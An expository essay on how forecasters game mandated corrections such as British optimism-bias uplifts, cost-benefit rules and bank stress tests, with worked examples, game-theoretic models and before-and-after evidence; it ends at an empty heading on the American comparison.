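# How Mandated Debiasing Procedures Are Gamed, and What That Means for AI Evaluation Rules

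## Mandated corrections for bias and the ways they can be gamed

Governments often have to act on forecasts from people with a stake in the result. A city that wants a tram line estimates its cost, an agency that wants a new regulation estimates its benefits, and a bank that wants to pay dividends reports how well it would survive a recession. Such forecasts tend to err in the forecaster's favour, so governments have introduced mandated procedures, which are methods of forecasting, appraisal or testing that they require before granting approval or money. But once money depends on the result, forecasters have a reason to game the procedure instead of improving the forecast. Gaming means changing inputs, methods, timing or classification to get a better result from a procedure without improving what it measures.

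Lawmakers have begun to write similar requirements for artificial intelligence. These evaluation mandates are legal duties to test an AI system, or to have others test it, and to report or act on the result. They are too recent to have much of a record. Most of what we know about gaming comes from older procedures, which governments have applied to American regulations since 1981, British construction budgets since 2003 and the largest banks since 2009.

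### Optimism and misrepresentation

Public works show the underlying problem most clearly. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports average cost overruns, adjusted for inflation, of 44.7 per cent for rail projects, 33.8 per cent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 per cent for roads. Passenger numbers on new railways averaged 51.4 per cent below forecast. Cost forecasts had not become more accurate in the 70 years the data covered.

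Forecasters have usually blamed their errors on poor data and crude models. Flyvbjerg rejected that explanation for two reasons. Honest technical errors should average about zero, but the recorded errors average far above it. Errors caused by bad data should also shrink as data and methods improve, and these had not. This points to bias but doesn't show what kind.

Optimism bias is the tendency to expect lower costs, shorter schedules and larger benefits than experience warrants, without intent to mislead. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman saw it in a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared, and he recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team went ahead anyway and took eight years. The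 expert had known about the other teams all along but had not thought to use that knowledge. People like this want to be right, so a procedure that makes them look up the record helps them.

Strategic misrepresentation is deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to win approval. Flyvbjerg's standard example is cities competing for national rail money, where a city that corrects its forecast while its rivals do not will lose. British planners and consultants had told him much the same. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004), guidance he wrote with the consultancy COWI for the Department for Transport, quotes a planner as saying, "You will often as a planner know the real costs." The planner added that councillors did not want to hear them because high costs reduced the chance of national funding. Local authorities generally paid nothing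 towards major schemes, and ministers had never cancelled one for cost overruns after it had passed the business case, the document on which they decide whether to build.

Better information does little for a planner who already knows the likely cost and understates it on purpose. An optimistic planner who learns that similar railways overran by 40 per cent will probably raise the estimate, while a strategic one now knows how large a correction to expect. Flyvbjerg conceded that where misrepresentation dominates, nobody is asking for accuracy. He therefore wanted independent reviewers, promoters who carry the financial risk of their own forecasts, and professional or even criminal penalties for people who repeatedly mislead. He also expected optimism and misrepresentation to occur together in most large projects, which makes it hard to know in advance how much a better forecasting method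 can achieve by itself.

### Uplifts, cost-benefit rules and stress tests

An uplift is a percentage added to a project's base estimate (its cost estimate before any allowance for risk or optimism bias) to correct for past underestimation. British transport uplifts come from reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from the recorded outcomes of similar completed projects. The analyst begins by choosing a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to resemble the new one. For each past project the analyst divides the actual cost by the estimated cost and subtracts one, which gives the overrun, and then ranks the overruns from lowest to highest. It remains to decide where in that distribution the new project belongs and how much risk the funder will accept. For an average project the rule is

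budget = base estimate × (1 + overrun at the chosen percentile).

The P50 budget, set at the 50th percentile, should have a 50 per cent chance of being enough. The P80 and P90 budgets should have chances of 80 and 90 per cent.

Cost-benefit rules require an agency to estimate a proposal's costs and benefits to society in money. The benefit-cost ratio is the value of the expected benefits divided by that of the expected costs. American presidents have required such analysis of major federal regulations by executive order since 1981. British departments must follow *The Green Book* (2026), the Treasury's appraisal manual, whenever they propose significant public spending. These rules discipline agencies by making them enter every cost beside every benefit, including costs that fall on other people. The Treasury tells appraisers not to reject a proposal merely because its ratio falls below a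 fixed figure, since some benefits have no credible price. It also requires them to adjust for optimism bias within the analysis, so in Britain an uplift is usually part of a cost-benefit analysis.

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a specified severe downturn. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors write the scenario, so a bank can't assume a mild recession. A bank that falls short may have to raise capital or pay out less to its shareholders. American and European supervisors made these tests routine after the 2008 financial crisis.

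### An uplift worked through

The Department for Transport renewed its evidence in 2020. Oxford Global Projects (2020), in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, collected cost records for 355 completed rail projects. Half of them overran their base estimates by 19 per cent or less, and 80 per cent of them by 60 per cent or less. A new railway with a base estimate of £100m therefore gets a P50 budget of £119m and a P80 budget of £160m. The extra £41m lowers the chance of an overrun from one in two to one in five. (The consultants call these levels RCF50 and RCF80, because engineers also use P50 and P80 for budgets that they build up from a list of a project's own risks.)

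For a rail scheme at its final stage of approval, the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) requires a British promoter to add the average overrun, 30 per cent, to the cost in the economic appraisal. That average is well above the median because a minority of schemes have very large overruns. A railway estimated at £100m therefore goes into the cost-benefit calculation at £130m.

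The uplift depends a good deal on the reference class. In 2004 Flyvbjerg had only 46 rail projects, three of them British, and they gave uplifts of 40 per cent at the median and 57 per cent at the 80th percentile. The 18 British projects in the 2020 data give 12 and 68 per cent. On those figures the P50 budget for the same railway could be £140m or £112m, even without any gaming. The comparison is rough, because the two studies treated contingency allowances differently. Flyvbjerg suspected that all such uplifts were on the low side, because managers of projects that went badly have the least reason to hand over their accounts.

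### How Britain came to require uplifts

Before 2003 the Treasury dealt with optimism indirectly, by having appraisers discount future costs and benefits at 6 per cent a year, a rate that included an unstated margin for risk and over-optimism. The method was crude because it treated every kind of project alike and favoured those whose costs came later. The Treasury commissioned the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald to measure optimism directly. The minister Andrew Smith told Parliament that the study would assess cost overruns, delays and benefit shortfalls in major procurement over 20 years (Hansard, 2001).

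Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002) began with 80 projects and kept the 50 that had usable records. Each of the 50 was worth more than £40m. In conventionally procured projects, capital costs exceeded the estimates by 47 per cent on average and the works took 17 per cent longer than planned. In privately financed projects, the capital overrun was 1 per cent. However, the consultants measured private overruns from the full business case and conventional overruns from earlier outlines, when estimates are less precise, so the comparison overstates the advantage of private finance.

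The Treasury acted on the findings in the 2003 edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book*, which cut the discount rate to 3.5 per cent and introduced an explicit adjustment for optimism bias. Under HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, appraisers start from an upper figure for their type of project: 24 per cent on the capital cost of a standard building, 51 per cent for a non-standard one, 66 per cent for non-standard civil engineering and 200 per cent for equipment and software development. They may then reduce the figure as they show that they have the risks under control. Some of these numbers rest on thin evidence. Mott MacDonald had recorded an average overrun of 214 per cent for equipment and development, and acknowledged that a single project had greatly affected the average.

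The Department for Transport adopted reference class forecasting for roads, railways, bridges and tunnels, and from August 2004 local authorities applying for transport funding had to use Flyvbjerg's uplifts. In 2013, the National Audit Office's *Over optimism in government projects* still described over-optimism as a particularly persistent problem, but this does not show whether forecasts had improved since 2004.

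### Ways of gaming

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. Goodhart's law applies to uplifts because they are accurate only if promoters go on underestimating by about as much as they did before the uplifts existed.

The most direct way to exploit that assumption is *shading*, which means lowering an estimate because one expects a correction to raise it. An uplift multiplies whatever number the promoter supplies, so a promoter who expects another 30 per cent on top can submit a smaller base estimate and still get the total they want. Kahneman's curriculum expert, by contrast, arrived at seven years or more without using his colleagues' guess of 18 to 30 months.

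*Choosing a favourable category* lets a project's sponsors reduce the correction without falsifying any figures. Reclassifying a £100m building from "non-standard" to "standard" lowers its corrected cost from £151m to £124m. The Treasury counts a building as non-standard if it is innovative, mostly unique or highly complex, and a hospital's sponsors can dispute whether each of those terms applies. Under the 2004 transport uplifts, a guided bus on wheels counted as a road, with a median uplift of 15 per cent, and a guided bus on tracks counted as a railway, with a median uplift of 40 per cent. Flyvbjerg cautioned at the time that such discretion could let optimism back into the estimates.

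Promoters can also *adjust the model*. The Treasury illustrates its method with a specialist hospital whose base estimate is £100m, or £151m with the full uplift. The project team then shows how it will manage five sources of risk, at a cost of £0.89m, and the forecast falls to about £140m. One of the five reductions costs nothing, because the team merely promises to consider only contractors who have done such work before. The Treasury asks for clear evidence and independent verification before it accepts a reduction. It also advises officials to withhold or qualify approval where the remaining uplift is high, which gives the team a strong reason to find reductions.

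Benefit-cost ratios leave similar room for gaming. Suppose a proposal has benefits of £200m, costs of £100m and £20m of damage from carbon emissions. Counting the damage as a cost gives a ratio of 200 to 120, or 1.67, while subtracting it from the benefits gives 180 to 100, or 1.8, even though society gains £80m either way. The UK government acknowledges the ambiguity and asks appraisers to explain which treatment they chose.

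*Staying below a threshold* avoids part of the procedure. The Department for Transport requires a quantified risk assessment, a costed list of a project's own risks and their probabilities, only for schemes with a base cost above £5m in 2010 prices. A promoter can get under that limit by trimming a scheme or splitting it in two.

*Timing* matters because corrections and measurements apply at particular points in time. The prescribed rail uplift is 56 per cent for a scheme at its first stage, 33 per cent at the second and 30 per cent at the third, because estimates are expected to become more reliable as design proceeds. A promoter who presents a first-stage sketch as a second-stage design takes £23m off the corrected cost of a railway estimated at £100m. Banks can similarly engage in window-dressing, temporarily improving the figures that supervisors will use in a test.

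*Box-ticking* means carrying out the required steps without letting them affect the decision. Unlike in all of these other methods, every number may be an honest estimate. One of Flyvbjerg's interviewees said of the business case, "It's all about passing the test." Flyvbjerg concluded that local authorities had done risk analysis just well enough to pass, but not well enough to reveal what a scheme would probably cost. Most interviewees attributed this more to routine than to intent to cheat.

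### What would count as evidence of gaming

An overrun by itself is not evidence of gaming, because one project in five should exceed a P80 budget even if everyone involved was honest and competent. If half of a large group of projects exceed their P80 budgets, something has gone wrong, but the cause may be an unsuitable reference class or a rise in construction prices that affected them all at once.

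Selection can produce the same pattern. Suppose five cities each plan a tram line that will cost £100m, and their honest estimates are £80m, £90m, £100m, £110m and £120m. The estimates are right on average, but a government that funds the line with the lowest estimate will see a 25 per cent overrun, because it has picked the largest underestimate.

A more specific sign of gaming is behaviour that tracks the rule's dates and thresholds. If base estimates drop when an uplift comes into force, while designs and prices stay the same, estimators are probably shading them. A cluster of schemes just under £5m, with few just over, suggests that promoters are avoiding the threshold. Bank balance sheets that shrink before each reporting date and recover afterwards point to window-dressing. Where the procedure is an examination, the examiner can compare scores on the published questions with scores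 on a holdout test, whose questions or scenarios are not disclosed in advance. If the two tests are equally difficult, much higher scores on the published questions mean that those scores overstate ability, though the cause may be innocent familiarity with the questions rather than deliberate preparation.

Intent is harder to establish and usually takes documents or testimony. Even testimony can be ambiguous. One project manager told Flyvbjerg's team that people intentionally made projects look as good as possible, "and that is for sure", but then corrected himself, saying "I don't think it is very deliberate." He explained that everybody knew about the competition and nobody had paid much attention to costs. The interviews also took place before the transport uplifts came into force, so they are evidence of pressure to understate costs but not of how promoters responded to the correction.

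Box-ticking is the hardest kind of gaming to detect. An agency that approves every proposal after appraisal may be ignoring the appraisals, or its staff may be dropping weak proposals early because they know an appraisal is coming. Distinguishing the two requires records of the drafts that sponsors changed or abandoned before submission.

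## What theory predicts when forecasters expect to be corrected

A sponsor who knows the size of an uplift can work backwards from the figure they want officials to see. Suppose a project will cost £100m and its sponsor, who knows this, wants the approved figure to read £80m. With no uplift the sponsor submits £80m, and the project overruns by 25 per cent. Officials respond with an uplift of 25 per cent, which would produce exactly the right figure if the sponsor went on submitting £80m. Instead the sponsor submits £64m, which the uplift turns back into £80m. In general,

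base estimate submitted = figure wanted ÷ (1 + uplift).

The finished project costs 56 per cent more than its £64m base estimate. If officials re-estimate the uplift from the new overruns, they will raise it to 56 per cent, and the next sponsor in the same position will submit a base estimate of £51.2m.

| Uplift in force | Base estimate submitted | Approved figure | Overrun against base estimate | Overrun against approved figure |
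|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £80m | £80m | 25% | 25% |
| 25% | £64m | £80m | 56% | 25% |
| 56% | £51.2m | £80m | 95% | 25% |
| 95% | £41m | £80m | 144% | 25% |

Each revision multiplies one plus the uplift by 1.25, the ratio of the true cost to the figure the forecaster wants. The tenth uplift would exceed 800 per cent, but the approved figure would still be £80m.

The testable prediction is that overruns measured against the base estimate should grow after a mandate. A sincerely optimistic sponsor would keep submitting £80m, and the overrun against the base estimate would stay at 25 per cent. Overruns against the approved figure are a poorer guide, because they can shrink even when sponsors shade their estimates. A sponsor who only partly offsets the uplift and submits £70m gets an approved figure of £87.5m. The overrun against the base estimate then rises from 25 to 43 per cent, while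 the overrun against the approved figure falls to 14 per cent.

A uniform uplift gives even accurate forecasters with no wish to deceive a reason to shade their estimates. If a sponsor submits an accurate estimate of £100m, a 25 per cent uplift raises the approved figure to £125m, which is too high. To get £100m approved, the sponsor has to submit £80m.

### What stops the spiral

No real uplift has reached 800 per cent, so something must limit shading. One possible limit is that lying puts engineers' professional reputations at risk and requires false supporting figures. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses a sender who reports private information to a decision-maker and faces a penalty for misrepresenting it. The sender still exaggerates in almost every case, and the size of the penalty determines by how much. Many senders also make the same extreme claim, so the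 decision-maker can't tell them apart.

Even a crude limit on shading can end the spiral. Suppose the sponsor's engineers refuse to sign any estimate below £60m. When the uplift reaches 56 per cent, the sponsor would like to submit £51.2m but has to submit £60m, and the approved figure rises to £93.75m. The overrun against the base estimate is now 67 per cent. Officials adopt that as the next uplift, which raises the £60m estimate to £100m. The budget is then correct, even though the sponsor is still shading as far as possible.

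This works only if all sponsors are alike. Suppose a scrupulous sponsor submits £90m and an unscrupulous one £60m for projects that will each cost £100m. The average overrun is 39 per cent, and an uplift of that size gives approved figures of £125m and £83m. Their average is close to the actual cost, but the unscrupulous sponsor's project still looks a third cheaper.

Independent estimates address the cause of the problem, because the uplift then multiplies a number that the sponsor didn't choose. But the independent estimator usually depends on the sponsor for information about the site and the design.

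Audit works by making shading risky. If G is what the sponsor gains by shading, p the chance of detection and F the penalty, shading pays only when

G > p × F.

Suppose a sponsor cares only about the expected outcome and would gain £10m from shading. To deter that sponsor, the penalty would have to be at least £200m if the chance of detection were one in 20, or £20m if it were one in two. Few local authorities could pay £200m, so audits need a good chance of detecting the shading.

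Auditors also need to avoid punishing honest mistakes. A project estimated at £64m may end up costing £100m because its sponsor was dishonest or because the ground was bad. If auditors penalise 30 per cent of sponsors who shade their estimates and 20 per cent of those who don't, shading raises the risk of a penalty by only 10 percentage points, and the relevant p is that difference. *Truth and Deception* (2026) identifies a related drawback of enforcement. In its model, the sender has to report in an imperfect language that can't convey everything the sender knows, and the authority can punish only departures from what that language prescribes. Tougher enforcement reduces bias but makes the sender pass on more of the language's errors. For example, if auditors check every item against a standard price list, a cost estimator may stop correcting prices that are plainly wrong for the site.

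Governments can also make forecasters pay for their own overruns. *Explaining Cost Overruns of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects using a Signalling Game* (Cantarelli, Chorus and Cunningham, 2013) models a contractor bidding for a road. The contractor knows whether it can build the road at the low price, but the government sees only the bid. The government may accept a low bid even if it distrusts it. Suppose the road is worth £130m, the low bid is £100m, and 30 per cent of contractors would overrun by £60m. The government then gains £12m on average by accepting. If 60 per cent would overrun, it expects to lose £6m and does better to refuse.

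In this model, overruns occur in two equilibria, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone. In one, every contractor bids low. In the other, incapable contractors bid low as a bluff, capable ones bid high, and the government accepts every bid. Both equilibria disappear once the contractor has to bear part of any overrun. However, the payoffs imply that if the government accepts only low bids, this liability deters bluffing only when the contractor's share of the overrun exceeds the value of winning the contract, because an incapable contractor who bids honestly gets nothing. This is the audit condition again, for the case where the overrun is certain to be discovered.

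Cantarelli and colleagues also examined a benchmark, an imperfect independent signal of whether a contractor is capable, and compared it to reference class forecasting. The benchmark helps a good deal when everyone bids low, because the government can then pick out the capable contractors, but it is of limited use against bluffing. Making contractors bear overruns can lead to new kinds of gaming, because they may cut quality to stay within budget or, if they bear too much of the risk, submit unrealistically high bids. A benchmark can too, because contractors may hide information about their past performance.

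### Overruns without dishonesty

Everything so far assumes that someone understates costs, but honest estimates can lead to overruns too, as they did with the five tram lines. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that this can happen even when the government does not pick the cheapest proposal. Suppose that honest estimators are equally likely to put the cost of a £100m project at £80m or £120m. If the government builds everything estimated at £100m or less, every project it builds overruns by 25 per cent.

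The general result needs very little. Let X be a project's true payoff and Y the forecast of it, and suppose that forecasts are right on average across all candidates, so that E(Y − X) = 0. Decision-makers are more likely to choose a project the further Y exceeds some cutoff c, though other considerations may also influence them. Then, among the chosen projects,

E(Y − X | chosen) > 0.

Selected projects fall short of their forecasts on average because some were selected partly on forecasts that happened to be too favorable. Raising the cutoff makes the average shortfall larger, since a project then needs a more favorable forecast error to pass.

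To test whether the effect could be large, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail investments that had competed for a place in Sweden's national plan for 2010–2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the truth, added random errors that averaged zero, and selected the 100 projects with the highest apparent benefit-cost ratios. The selected projects overran by about 15 per cent on average when the errors had a standard deviation of about 30 per cent, and by about 30 per cent when it was 50 per cent. In a larger simulated pool with errors of 40 per cent, where only one project in ten was selected, overruns reached almost 40 per cent. Average overruns in 21 published studies ranged from zero to 50 per cent, so selection alone could plausibly account for many of them.

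This undermines Flyvbjerg's argument that honest errors should average about zero. They should across all proposals, but the record contains only those that governments chose. Flyvbjerg may still be right about the cause. Eliasson and Fosgerau accepted that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception, and claimed only that average overruns can't prove it.

If a government funds a fixed number of projects, adding the same percentage to every cost estimate doesn't change which ones it builds, because their ranking stays the same. The uplift still helps the treasury set aside enough money. Setting a different uplift for each class can improve the choice of projects if officials know in advance which classes tend to overrun most.

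### Telling shading from selection

Selection complicates the test for shading because an uplift can act as a stricter cutoff. Suppose four projects will each cost £100m, with honest estimates of £70m, £90m, £110m and £130m, and the government builds any project with an approved figure of up to £100m. Without an uplift, it builds the projects estimated at £70m and £90m, which overrun by 27 per cent on average. With a 25 per cent uplift, the £90m estimate becomes £112.5m, so the government builds only the £70m project, which overruns by 43 per cent. Average overruns against the base estimate rise after the mandate, as they would if forecasters had shaded their estimates, even though the estimates are the same as before.

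Researchers could distinguish shading from selection by examining rejected proposals as well as approved ones. If sponsors are shading, base estimates should fall across all candidates, including those that are rejected. If selection is responsible, the candidates' estimates should stay where they were while fewer projects win approval. Rejected projects never have a final cost, so researchers would need to compare their estimates with something else, such as estimates of the same designs by engineers with no stake in approval. Cantarelli and colleagues likewise argued that a complete database should include projects that never reached a contract.

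A more convenient test would use only completed projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that if each forecast is the true payoff plus an error, selection produces the largest errors among the projects with the lowest true payoffs. Researchers can check for this pattern with a regression. Finding it would be evidence of selection but wouldn't rule out deception, because sponsors of weak projects also have the most to gain by exaggerating.

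Studies that begin at a project's final go-ahead can miss most of the growth in its estimated cost. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, tracked 292 Swedish investments from their first appearance in a national plan. Estimates rose by almost 60 per cent on average before the projects were ready to start, and by only another 7 per cent from then to completion. Sweden rarely cancels projects once they are in the plan, so it effectively chooses them early, when estimates are least reliable.

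The increases were also uneven. Half of the projects had increases of 20 per cent or less, and the most common change was close to zero. If every sponsor had understated costs by the same proportion, the whole distribution would have shifted upwards. The Swedish figures instead suggest severe underestimates in a minority of cases. These could reflect misrepresentation by a few promoters, but also design additions or unexpected ground conditions. Eliasson thought that the Swedish Transport Administration, which plans the projects, had little reason to understate costs because its budget doesn't depend on individual estimates. Local beneficiaries do have a reason to understate them. He concluded that it may not be possible to separate optimism, misrepresentation and selection.

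### Thresholds

Fixed limits give a sharper test, because they reward shading only for some projects. Suppose a government approves schemes estimated at up to £100m, and sponsors can take up to £10m off an estimate without reviewers noticing. Shading doesn't help a sponsor whose honest estimate is £95m, which would pass anyway, or £140m, which would still be over the limit. Sponsors with honest estimates between £100m and £110m all submit £100m. The submitted figures pile up at the limit, with a gap just above it.

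Selection produces no such pile-up in the submitted figures, because it removes expensive schemes from those the government builds but leaves the distribution of proposed costs smooth. Researchers can look for a pile-up before any project finishes, and an uplift makes the test stronger. When a 25 per cent uplift comes into force, a £100m limit on the approved figure becomes an £80m limit on the base estimate, so a pile-up caused by the limit should move from £100m to £80m.

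This kind of gaming is easy to miss in average overruns. If one proposal in ten falls in the range where sponsors gain from shading their estimates, and those sponsors take off £5m on average, the average estimate across all proposals drops by only £0.5m. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) makes the general point with a model in which several people with related information report at the same time. If they all inflate their reports by the same amount, the result looks like honest reporting of different facts. But in the model, those who distort all choose the same value, and honest reports would not cluster in that way. With enough reporters, a statistical test will almost certainly detect the cluster.

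A pile-up may also reflect real savings, since sponsors may remove a bridge or a station to bring a scheme within the limit. Final costs would help distinguish these savings from estimates that were merely lowered. Schemes that became cheaper should overrun no more than others, while those with merely lowered estimates should overrun by about 5 per cent more in this example.

### Rewarding one task among several

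Cost is only one of the things a government cares about in a project. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer can measure some parts of a job but not others. Its main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills that the tests covered. The paper shows that the critics could be right even if the tests measured the basic skills perfectly.

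In their model, the worker divides effort between two tasks, and effort spent on one makes effort on the other more costly. Suppose the employer can measure the first task without error but can't measure the second at all. The best reward per unit of the measured task is then

reward = B₁ − B₂ × s,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and s is the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and s is one half, the employer should pay 6 rather than the full 10. If B₂ is 20, the best reward is zero.

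The result is more extreme when effort moves freely between tasks and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. Any reward for measured work then draws all the effort to it, leaving the employer with nothing of value. A fixed wage is best because the worker is then willing to do a moderate amount of work and divide it as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do. A commercial buyer can specify and check the quality of the work, so the builder is less able to save time by doing it badly.

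A mandate that rewards accurate cost forecasts faces the same problem. A manager can keep costs in line with the forecast by dropping stations, using cheaper materials or postponing repairs. The forecast then looks accurate because the manager changed the project to fit it. Overrun figures alone can't reveal this, so evaluators of the mandate should also check what the government got for its money.

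The argument assumes that people will do some useful work without a reward, which is plausible for teachers and engineers but less so for a promoter who cares only about approval, so it is not a general case against measurement. It also reverses when the tasks support each other. If a careful cost estimate makes it easier to find a better design, s is negative and the reward should be larger than B₁. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers do best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and to reward the first worker more strongly. Governments could apply this by taking cost estimation away from the team that promotes a project.

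### Banks and regulators that anticipate each other

The officials discussed so far apply a rule, and forecasters respond to it. Bank supervisors have more discretion, and banks try to guess how supervisors will use it. *Stress Testing and Bank Lending* (Shapiro and Zeng, 2020) models a bank that undergoes two stress tests. The regulator learns whether the bank's risky loan is good or bad, then passes or fails the bank. A bank that fails must raise new capital, which reduces its owners' share of the profits. Before the second test, the bank chooses between another risky loan and a safe investment.

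The bank doesn't know what kind of regulator it faces. A lenient regulator passes every bank, a strict one fails every bank, and a strategic one weighs the benefits of lending against the cost of bank failures. The bank uses the result of the first test to revise its beliefs about the regulator. If it thinks the regulator is probably lenient, it makes the risky loan, because it expects that it won't have to raise capital. If it thinks the regulator is probably strict, it may choose the safe investment. A strategic regulator knows this and may use the first test to build a reputation.

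Three kinds of equilibrium are possible. In an informative equilibrium, the strategic regulator passes banks with good loans and fails banks with bad ones. In a tough equilibrium, it also fails some banks with good loans, to discourage risk-taking later. In a soft equilibrium, it passes some banks with bad loans, to encourage lending. A tough equilibrium can arise when risky lending benefits society little, and a soft one when it benefits society a great deal. When the benefit is moderate, the test is always informative.

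An informative and a tough equilibrium can exist under identical conditions, because each side's expectations can justify the other's behaviour. Suppose the bank initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the regulator is lenient, a 20 per cent chance that it is strict and a 60 per cent chance that it is strategic. Half of all risky loans are good, and a bad loan defaults one time in five. If the bank expects a strategic regulator to pass every good loan and no bad ones, then after a pass and a repaid loan it puts the chance of a lenient regulator at 38 per cent. If it expects a strategic regulator to fail half of the good loans as well, a pass is stronger evidence of leniency, and the bank puts the chance at 55 per cent. The bank is then more inclined to take risks after a pass, which gives a strategic regulator a reason to pass fewer banks, as the bank expected.

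Softness can sustain itself in a similar way. When a bank expects a strategic regulator to pass some bad loans, it takes a fail as stronger evidence of strictness and lends less afterwards, which gives the regulator more reason to avoid failing it. Wherever the informative equilibrium coexists with a tough or soft one, the informative one is better for society, but the model doesn't guarantee that the bank and the regulator will end up in it.

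A pass rate can therefore be misleading even if no bank has manipulated anything. A high rate may mean that banks are sound or that the regulator wants them to lend. The model has no window-dressing, because the regulator always learns the true quality of the loan. Shapiro and Zeng also considered tests that banks run themselves, as in Europe, but left out a bank's temptation to cheat on its own test.

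### When the rule is uncertain

The sponsor in the shading example can offset the uplift exactly only if it knows what the uplift will be. Suppose it knows only that the uplift will fall between 10 and 40 per cent. A submission of £64m then produces an approved figure between £70.4m and £89.6m. A sponsor who wants a lower figure still gains by shading, so secrecy doesn't remove the incentive and can even strengthen it. If £80m is a ceiling that the project must not exceed, a cautious sponsor will assume the highest uplift and submit £57m.

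If sponsors have to guess where a threshold lies, they will aim at different figures, so the cluster around it will spread out and become harder to detect, even though some sponsors will still be shading their forecasts. With audits, sponsors are deterred by their own estimate of the chance of detection, so auditors can keep their choice of projects secret as long as sponsors believe that audits are frequent enough.

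In the multitask model, a worker needs to know which tasks are rewarded in order to shift effort toward them. A teacher who knows that a test covers only arithmetic can concentrate on arithmetic without knowing how the scores affect pay. If the test might cover any part of the mathematics course, the teacher has a reason to teach all of it. Creative writing would still suffer, because no mathematics test measures it.

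Selection produces overruns whenever uncertain estimates influence the choice of projects, even if the estimators have never heard of an uplift. Keeping the uplift rule secret would therefore not prevent these overruns.

The self-fulfilling equilibria in stress tests depend on the bank's uncertainty about the regulator. When Shapiro and Zeng let a strategic regulator commit publicly to a rule for passing and failing banks, only one equilibrium remained. The regulator might still choose a tough or soft rule to influence lending, but it would do so openly. Such a commitment is hard to keep under political pressure. Shapiro and Zeng's result also concerns only how the regulator will act on its findings. It doesn't settle whether supervisors should publish the models they use to calculate losses, since a bank that knew the models might rearrange its balance sheet to suit them.

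## Forecast accuracy before and after Britain required uplifts

Britain has required uplifts for more than twenty years, so many of the first projects to use them have now finished. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) compared final costs with budgets for 39 British transport projects that were approved after 2003, were finished before 2019 and cost more than $100m each. They went over budget by an average of 5 per cent after inflation. The Treasury's consultants, Mott MacDonald, had found an average overrun of 38 per cent for projects from the two decades before the mandate. For conventionally procured projects alone, the average overrun fell from 47 to 4 per cent.

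Luck can't explain a fall of that size. The later average is imprecise because there were few projects and their results varied widely. The true figure could plausibly lie between 8 per cent under budget and 18 per cent over, but even 18 per cent is less than half the earlier average. Without one project that overran by 176 per cent, the later average would drop from 5 per cent to below 1 per cent. However, the two averages may not measure the same thing.

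### Different projects, stages and budgets

Park had to use Mott MacDonald's published averages for the earlier period, because British departments keep such records for only about six years. Mott MacDonald's projects included prisons, hospitals, defence equipment and software, whereas 35 of Park's 39 were roads. The closest match in the earlier review is standard civil engineering, which consists mainly of roads. Its average overrun was 44 per cent, though one project with a major environmental problem strongly influenced that figure.

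The two studies also started measuring at different points. A British project goes through a strategic outline case, an outline business case and a full business case before it wins final approval. Mott MacDonald measured conventional projects from one of the first two. Park measured from the budget at construction approval, after the design was complete. The starting point makes a large difference. In *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, British roads overran by an average of 46 per cent against the strategic outline case, 23 per cent against the outline business case and 20 per cent against the full business case.

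The studies also treat contingency, money set aside for risks, differently. Park's budgets include it, but Mott MacDonald sometimes couldn't tell whether an estimate did. An uplift is a kind of contingency, so adding one to a budget reduces the overrun even if the underlying estimate is no better.

Suppose a road ends up costing £120m. Based on the averages for British roads, its estimated cost would have been about £82m in the strategic outline case and £100m in the full business case. Adding the 2004 median uplift for roads, 15 per cent, to the £100m gives a budget of £115m.

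| Starting figure | Amount | Overrun when the road costs £120m |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic outline case | £82m | 46% |
| Base estimate in the full business case | £100m | 20% |
| Budget with a 15% uplift | £115m | 4% |

Mott MacDonald's figure of 44 per cent for standard civil engineering is close to the first overrun, and Park's average of 4.7 per cent for roads is close to the last. The whole improvement could therefore have happened without anyone getting better at estimating costs.

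This calculation is only a rough guide. The 46 per cent is uncertain because the 2020 figures for early stages appear to come from applying the same adjustment to every project type. At the 80th percentile, the overrun is 61 percentage points higher at the first stage than at the last for each of railways, roads, buildings, software and trains. It is also unclear how many of Park's road budgets included a 15 per cent uplift. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues noted in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (2021) that the uplift for roads at final approval was then only 3 per cent under the Department for Transport's guidance. Where a project had its own risk assessment, promoters added the 3 per cent to a cost that already allowed for the risks assessed.

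Some of the improvement may have begun before the mandate. Mott MacDonald found that optimism declined over the 20 years it studied, and credited better risk management, more careful project definition and closer work with contractors. It suggested that a well-managed standard civil engineering project should aim for an allowance of only 3 per cent by contract award. This was a target rather than a measured average, but the consultants apparently thought overruns as small as Park's were achievable when measured from a late starting point.

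Park acknowledged that the sample excludes cancelled projects and any increase in cost before the design was complete. Both omissions probably make the later record look better. Some of the cancelled projects were among the worst, and in Eliasson's Swedish data, most of the growth in estimated costs came before projects were ready to start.

### The American comparison

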